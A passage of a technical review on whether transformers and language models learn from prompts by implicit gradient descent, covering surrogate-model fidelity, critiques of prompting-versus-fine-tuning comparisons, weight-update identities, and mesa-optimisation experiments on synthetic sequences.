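The original network was almost perfect on new structures and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. At depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, it often succeeded where a copy compressed to eight dimensions failed. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions in the training data encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are enough for sequences like those in training, but the original network also relies on finer information about depth, which compression discards.

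They found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java functions. Compressed copies agreed with the original networks less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that require a precise rule, such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. Compressing a single attention head, which seems to be an induction head, cut agreement on repeated names to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

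Friedman and colleagues studied small networks, with three random seeds for each task, and simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger differences.

Compressed copies generalise less well than the original network, so researchers who rely on them will underestimate how well it generalises. Using OLS as a surrogate for a regression transformer leads to an overestimate, because OLS works at every input scale and the transformer does not. An underestimate isn't necessarily safer, since researchers who test a compressed copy for an unwanted ability may not find it even though the original network has it.

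A simplified model may match the original network's outputs yet contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack ones that it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "proxy fidelity problem". Even careful analysis of small networks can remain incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups. Researchers proposed one explanation of these networks in 2023 and another in 2024, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

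### How to test a surrogate

A fair test starts by fixing every setting of the surrogate on familiar data, as with a limited version of a known algorithm. Consider two surrogates for a network that learns a single coefficient from noise-free examples whose inputs have a mean square of 1. One is the earlier example of ten GD steps from zero with a learning rate of 0.5, and the other is ridge regression with a penalty $\lambda = 0.001n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The table shows how much of the coefficient each fails to recover.

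| Input scale | Ten GD steps | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 1 (familiar) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.02% |

On familiar inputs the two surrogates are practically indistinguishable, but halving or doubling the inputs separates them clearly.

Researchers should write down such predictions before running the network. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct predictions about unseen data are the main way to judge a theory's accuracy, and that AI researchers rarely make them. Testing a surrogate of training behaviour would mean predicting how a change will affect a full transformer and then training one. For example, researchers could test whether extra layers widen Adam's advantage in full transformers, as they do in linear models. They should also state which shift each prediction covers, since the one-hot copies matched the original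 on new bracket structures but not on deeper nesting.

Researchers should compare individual predictions as well as average errors. Suppose the network and the simplified model both have a mean squared error of 1. The mean squared difference between their predictions is 0 if they always make the same error, 2 if their errors are uncorrelated, and 4 if their errors are always equal and opposite.

Repeating the test on networks trained from different random seeds shows how close a match to expect. Biderman and colleagues note that even high-level findings can change with the seed. If a simplified model matches these networks as closely as they match one another, it has captured about as much as the training procedure determines.

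Finally, researchers can intervene on the network's activations. Barez and colleagues recommend interchange interventions, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another and compare the result with the surrogate's prediction. Suppose a surrogate implies that one activation holds the estimated slope. One prompt comes from $y = 2x$ with the query 3, and another from $y = 5x$. If researchers copy the activation from the second prompt into the first, the answer should change from 6 to 15. If it stays at 6, the network does not use that activation as the surrogate implies. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need a different intervention, because none of its tokens holds the slope. Gibson and colleagues' task-vector experiment successfully used this kind of intervention on familiar sequences. Repeating it on unfamiliar prompts would show whether the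 network still uses the same mechanism.

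## Do language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

There is little direct evidence that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent. A 2022 comparison found that putting examples in a prompt affects a language model somewhat like training it further on those examples, but later work found a similar degree of resemblance in untrained models. Researchers can also rewrite the effect of a prompt exactly as a change in the network's weights, but this works for untrained networks too. The best evidence for learned gradient descent outside regression comes from small transformers trained to predict synthetic sequences.

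### Why the regression results do not carry over

In the regression experiments, researchers trained and tested networks on prompts made of labelled pairs. Language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, which contains few lists of such pairs, and their ability to learn from examples is a by-product. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that this difference in training affects the networks as well as the tasks. Training can specialise a regression network for one format and one family of functions, while a language model has to handle many kinds of text with the same weights.

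Shen and colleagues separate two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that this equivalence holds for any weights produced by training on text, and for any well-defined task. The constructions support only the first. They concede that the second may be too strong, and that a more reasonable version would restrict the tasks or the number of examples.

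They also compared the original construction's weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023. At that model's size, the construction's key and query matrices would be over 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA-7B's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weaker evidence against the construction than it looks, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors, and adjusting the weights to match, fills in most of the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

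### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Claims about language models often concern a different kind of gradient descent. In the regression work, the steps update a small linear model that exists only in the network's activations. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead proposed that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning, or further training of the language model's own weights.

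Their argument starts from the older link between attention and GD. If we drop the softmax, an attention layer's output for the attention query $q$ is

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top\Big)\,q,$$

where $x_i$ are the token vectors of the examples and $W_0$ is the matrix that the layer would apply without them. The sum resembles a weight update, because a GD step on a linear layer also adds products of two vectors. In a real GD step, however, one vector in each product is an error signal derived from a loss. Nothing in this formula makes $W_V x_i$ an error signal. The original construction achieves that only by choosing $W_V$ for the purpose.

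Dai and colleagues therefore tested GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six text classification datasets. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the same order as in the prompt. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
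|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors fixed by fine-tuning that prompting also fixed | 86% | 89% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention scores within the query text | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

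The first measure is high partly because prompting worked so well. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model classified 92.7% of queries correctly with examples in its prompt, while fine-tuning raised its accuracy only from 70.5% to 73.9%. Prompting also fixed 91.8% of the errors that fine-tuning fixed, but any method that accurate would probably fix most of them, however it worked.

The other measures are above their baselines but far below 1, the value for a perfect match. Random changes are also an easy baseline to beat. Prompting and fine-tuning both make the model better at the task, so their effects are likely to have something in common even if the mechanisms differ.

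Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention layer, adding a decaying average of earlier values to imitate the momentum term in some optimisers. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which was already known to help language models, so the improvement is not specific evidence for gradient descent.

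### The same scores without training

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and found problems with the measures and the baselines.

One problem is that Dai and colleagues rescaled all attention outputs to the same length before calculating how they had changed. Let $z$ be the output without examples. Suppose that prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$, each with three times the squared length of $z$. In high dimensions the three vectors are almost perpendicular, so $z+r$ and $z+r'$ are both twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the first change is

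$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r-z}{2\|z\|},$$

and the second is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain $-z$, which gives them a similarity of 0.25 although $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. That is higher than either average in the table. When Deutch and colleagues calculated the changes without rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

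They then measured the similarities in networks with random weights, which cannot learn from examples. They also replaced the measure of attention scores with one that compares how the scores change. These are the averages over five of the datasets:

| Network | Changes in attention outputs | Changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Random weights, but trained embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |

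Training does not change the first measure, so that measure cannot be evidence of a learned algorithm. The trained network scores higher on the second measure, but most of its lead over the fully random network comes from a single dataset.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a mismatch in how information flows. When a network processes a prompt, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer's weights also depends on all later layers, so a single forward pass has no obvious way to reproduce it. They tested a variant of GD without this mismatch, which converts each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction and trains the layer on that prediction alone. Over all six datasets, average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores, but remained low.

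The mismatch counts against implicit fine-tuning of the whole language model. It does not affect the regression constructions, whose implicit model has only one layer. Low scores also do not rule out a looser correspondence, because the measures compare the two procedures layer by layer.

### Different outputs and different sensitivity to order

Shen and colleagues compared outputs instead of internal activity. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples from each of four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned either all the weights or only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, which was a guess at where an implicit model might be.

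For each query, they compared the ten most probable next tokens. Prompting and fine-tuning had fewer of these tokens in common than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. However, models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes also tended to have few in common with one another, so little overlap doesn't reliably show that two models learned by different methods. The fine-tuning also made 200 passes over at most eight examples, which is very different from a few implicit steps of gradient descent.

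The accuracies are clearer evidence of a difference between prompting and fine-tuning. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached between 36% and 49% across datasets. It needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. They suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task from the examples and then use what it has already learned about that task.

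They also argue that in-context learning is not equivalent to ordinary GD because it depends on the order of the examples. Ordinary GD averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Reordering eight examples in the prompt changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities more than reordering the data for fine-tuning with SGD or Adam did.

This dependence on order rules out exact equivalence with GD on the full set of examples, but some gradient-based methods also depend on order, including the online GD that Ding and colleagues found in linear attention with a causal mask. Shen and colleagues could not test every possible implicit model, because the weights have far too many subsets to search.

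### Rewriting a prompt as a change in weights

An exact result from 2025 seems at first to settle the question in favour of implicit weight updates. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered a transformer block, in which an attention layer passes its output to an MLP. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query $x$ on its own, and $a_C$ the output when the prompt also contains the context $C$. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. Now define

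$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Since $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$, it follows that

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = Wa_C.$$

The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers in both cases. If $T_W$ is the output of the whole block,

$$T_W(C, x) = T_{W+\Delta W}(x).$$

Removing the context and changing the weights by $\Delta W$ therefore gives the same output as keeping the context. For example, if $W = (2, 1)$, $a = (1, 1)$ and $a_C = (3, 1)$, the context raises the MLP's first result from 3 to 7. The formula gives $\Delta W = (2, 2)$, and the new weights $(4, 3)$ applied to $a$ also give 7. Real blocks add their input back to their output, so a bias vector has to change as well.

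$\Delta W$ describes what the context does, but the network never computes it. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it cannot show that the network has learned anything, let alone a particular algorithm.

Dherin and colleagues then describe the changes as gradient descent (GD). As context tokens arrive one by one, the formula gives a sequence of weight matrices, and each change is a GD step with learning rate $1/\|a\|^2$ on a loss that is linear in $W$. But we can describe any sequence of numbers this way. Suppose a single weight moves from 3 to 1 and then to 4. With a learning rate of 1, the first move is a GD step on the loss $2w$ and the second is a GD step on the loss $-3w$. Neither loss has a minimum, and we could choose them only after seeing the moves. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the useful content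 is the form of the gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

To show that a model minimises a loss, researchers have to specify the loss in advance and check that the updates reduce it. Dherin and colleagues partly do this, though not for models trained on text. For linear attention with suitable weights, their update is exactly one GD step on the squared error, as in the original construction. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit updates reduced the test loss much as fine-tuning the MLP with SGD did, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions.

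The exact update also differs from ordinary learning because it depends on the query. A learning algorithm normally uses one set of weights for every query, whereas $\Delta W$ changes with $a$. In a one-layer model trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues fitted a single fixed update to as many as 100 queries. The more queries they used, the better the update reproduced the effect of the context on new queries. The same experiment on a language model would be more informative than the exact identity, because a fixed update could fail to reproduce the context's effect.

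### Tests on pretrained models

In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the identity to every token position, later blocks and layer normalisation. They checked it on a five-layer transformer trained on regression and left language models for later work.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) adapted the earlier proof to recent open models, which lack the bias vectors it needed. They tested the result on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and calculated new weights for each token of the answer. The altered model's scores for the next token were almost identical to those of the original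 model with the prompt.

This confirms that the algebra holds in real language models. It does not test whether they learn by gradient descent, because the Mars prompt contains no labelled examples and defines no obvious loss. Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same outputs.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes a more direct test of the gradient descent hypothesis, using TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The model receives examples of random linear functions, and the researchers compare its mean squared error with that of one GD step from zero and that of GD++. They use sine waves as an out-of-distribution test. However, the paper gives no results for TinyLlama, so the experiment is not evidence for either side.

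Chandrupatla and colleagues report language model results for GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model, which had to classify points written out as lists of numbers. The models often classified new points correctly, and generally did better when the classes were further apart. They were less reliable when the researchers hid the label of one example and asked for it. These accuracies measure how well the models learn, but do not show which algorithm they use.

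Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extended the analogy to reinforcement learning in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. For prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores, they proved that attention with particular weights can combine the answers in proportion to their rewards, much as the training algorithm REINFORCE does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions and, like the regression constructions, the proof shows only what attention can represent.

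### Evidence from sequence prediction

A network that learned to run gradient descent would be a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself optimises something. AI safety researchers are interested in mesa-optimisers because the objective such a system optimises could differ from the one its developers trained it on.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for mesa-optimisers under conditions somewhat closer to language modelling. They trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, without any labelled pairs. In the simplest case, each observation depends on the one before it:

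$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}.$$

Every sequence has a new random matrix $W^*$, so accurate prediction requires an estimate of $W^*$ from the sequence so far. The hypothesis is that the network finds an estimate $\Phi$ by gradient-based steps that reduce

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\|s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i\|^2.$$

As in Vladarean and colleagues' task, neighbouring observations serve as inputs and labels.

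The evidence is strongest for one layer of linear attention. When each token already contained two neighbouring observations, the trained weights and the loss both matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. For a six-layer version, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy. The resulting formula was too complicated to recognise as a known algorithm, so they probed the layers instead. In deeper layers, the probes found more accurate predictions of the next observation and more accurate versions of the inputs, transformed to even out the curvature of the loss.

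Von Oswald and colleagues then studied standard transformers with softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalisation. The first layer learned to combine neighbouring observations in one token, as the gradient-based algorithm requires. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any one of the later attention layers with linear attention hardly changed the loss. As sequences got longer, the error of a three-layer network fell almost exactly as it did for three steps of the algorithm, and the error of a seven-layer network almost exactly as it did for seven steps. They had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the networks. This is still a match in average errors, but it is more informative than a match with the best possible predictor.

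An unusual mistake provides further evidence. The researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and labels alternate. The networks had never seen such a task, but their error fell with more examples after a brief rise. The first layer joins every pair of neighbours, so for the prompt $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, it forms the correct pairs $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ and also the false pair $(y_1, x_2)$. A prompt with $n$ examples produces $n-1$ false pairs, which caused the rise in error. Least squares applied to the same pairs had a similar error curve. Large language models sometimes also get worse before they improve as examples are added to a prompt, and false pairs are one possible cause.

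These experiments partly answer the objection that researchers had trained the regression networks specifically to learn from labelled examples. The data still favour this kind of solution, because each sequence follows its own simple rule, which the network has to estimate. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are far from language and that mesa-optimisation needs more study outside such controlled settings.

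### Objections to the mesa-optimiser interpretation

Critics argue that toy regression is weak evidence about how GPT-like models learn from prompts. Suppose a prompt pairs "dog" with "chien" and "cat" with "chat", and then gives the word "horse". The two pairs aren't enough to work out "cheval", so the model must have learned the word in training, and the examples mainly show that the task is to translate into French. In a regression prompt, the examples contain everything needed to find the function, and the type of task is fixed in advance. To explain learning from prompts as GD, one would also have to specify how words become quantities in a regression problem and which loss the steps reduce.

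One possible reply is that GD could work on features the model learned in training. If the network already represents the French translation of each word, among many other facts about it, a few steps on two examples might be enough to select that feature. The construction that puts an MLP before linear attention works in roughly this way. For language models this remains a hypothesis, and testing it would require finding the features, the loss and the successive estimates inside a real model.

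A separate dispute is whether the layer counts as an "optimiser". The weights in the original construction contain the gradient formula for squared error, and the layer cannot switch to another loss, such as absolute error. On a strict definition, an optimiser searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside the system, so a layer that applies one fixed formula does not qualify. Without a requirement like this, we could call any program an optimiser by choosing an objective that its outputs happen to maximise. A looser definition requires only that the layer takes GD steps on some loss. Its defenders point out that ordinary neural network training is clearly optimisation, although it involves no plans or goals in the outside world.

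The choice of definition affects how relevant the experimental results are to safety, but it does not change the results themselves. A GD step on squared error does not evaluate what effects the network's outputs will have on the world, so finding one inside a transformer is not evidence that the transformer makes plans of its own.

### Layers that optimise by design

Engineers can also build the optimisation into the network, as in *MesaNet*. von Oswald and colleagues designed an earlier layer of this kind, the mesa-layer. For the keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ up to the current token, it finds

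$$\hat\Phi = \arg\min_\Phi\; \frac12\sum_i \|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

and outputs $\hat\Phi q$ for the attention query $q$. This is ridge regression of the values on the keys, with a penalty of $1/\lambda$. With a very small $\lambda$, the penalty dominates and the layer behaves like linear attention, apart from a scale factor.

A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted the synthetic sequences better than standard transformers with seven attention layers. The softmax layer joined neighbouring observations, and the mesa-layer then solved the regression problem in one step. The original mesa-layer has to process tokens in order, which makes training slow on current hardware. The delta-rule layer of Schlag and colleagues needs less computation, but it may need many tokens to approach the least-squares solution.

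Such layers minimise a squared error by design, so we don't need to ask whether an optimiser emerged in training. But training still determines the keys and values, and therefore which regression problem the layer solves. In a language model, that problem need not correspond to the task in the prompt, so knowing that the layer solves a regression problem is not enough to explain how the model arrived at its answer.
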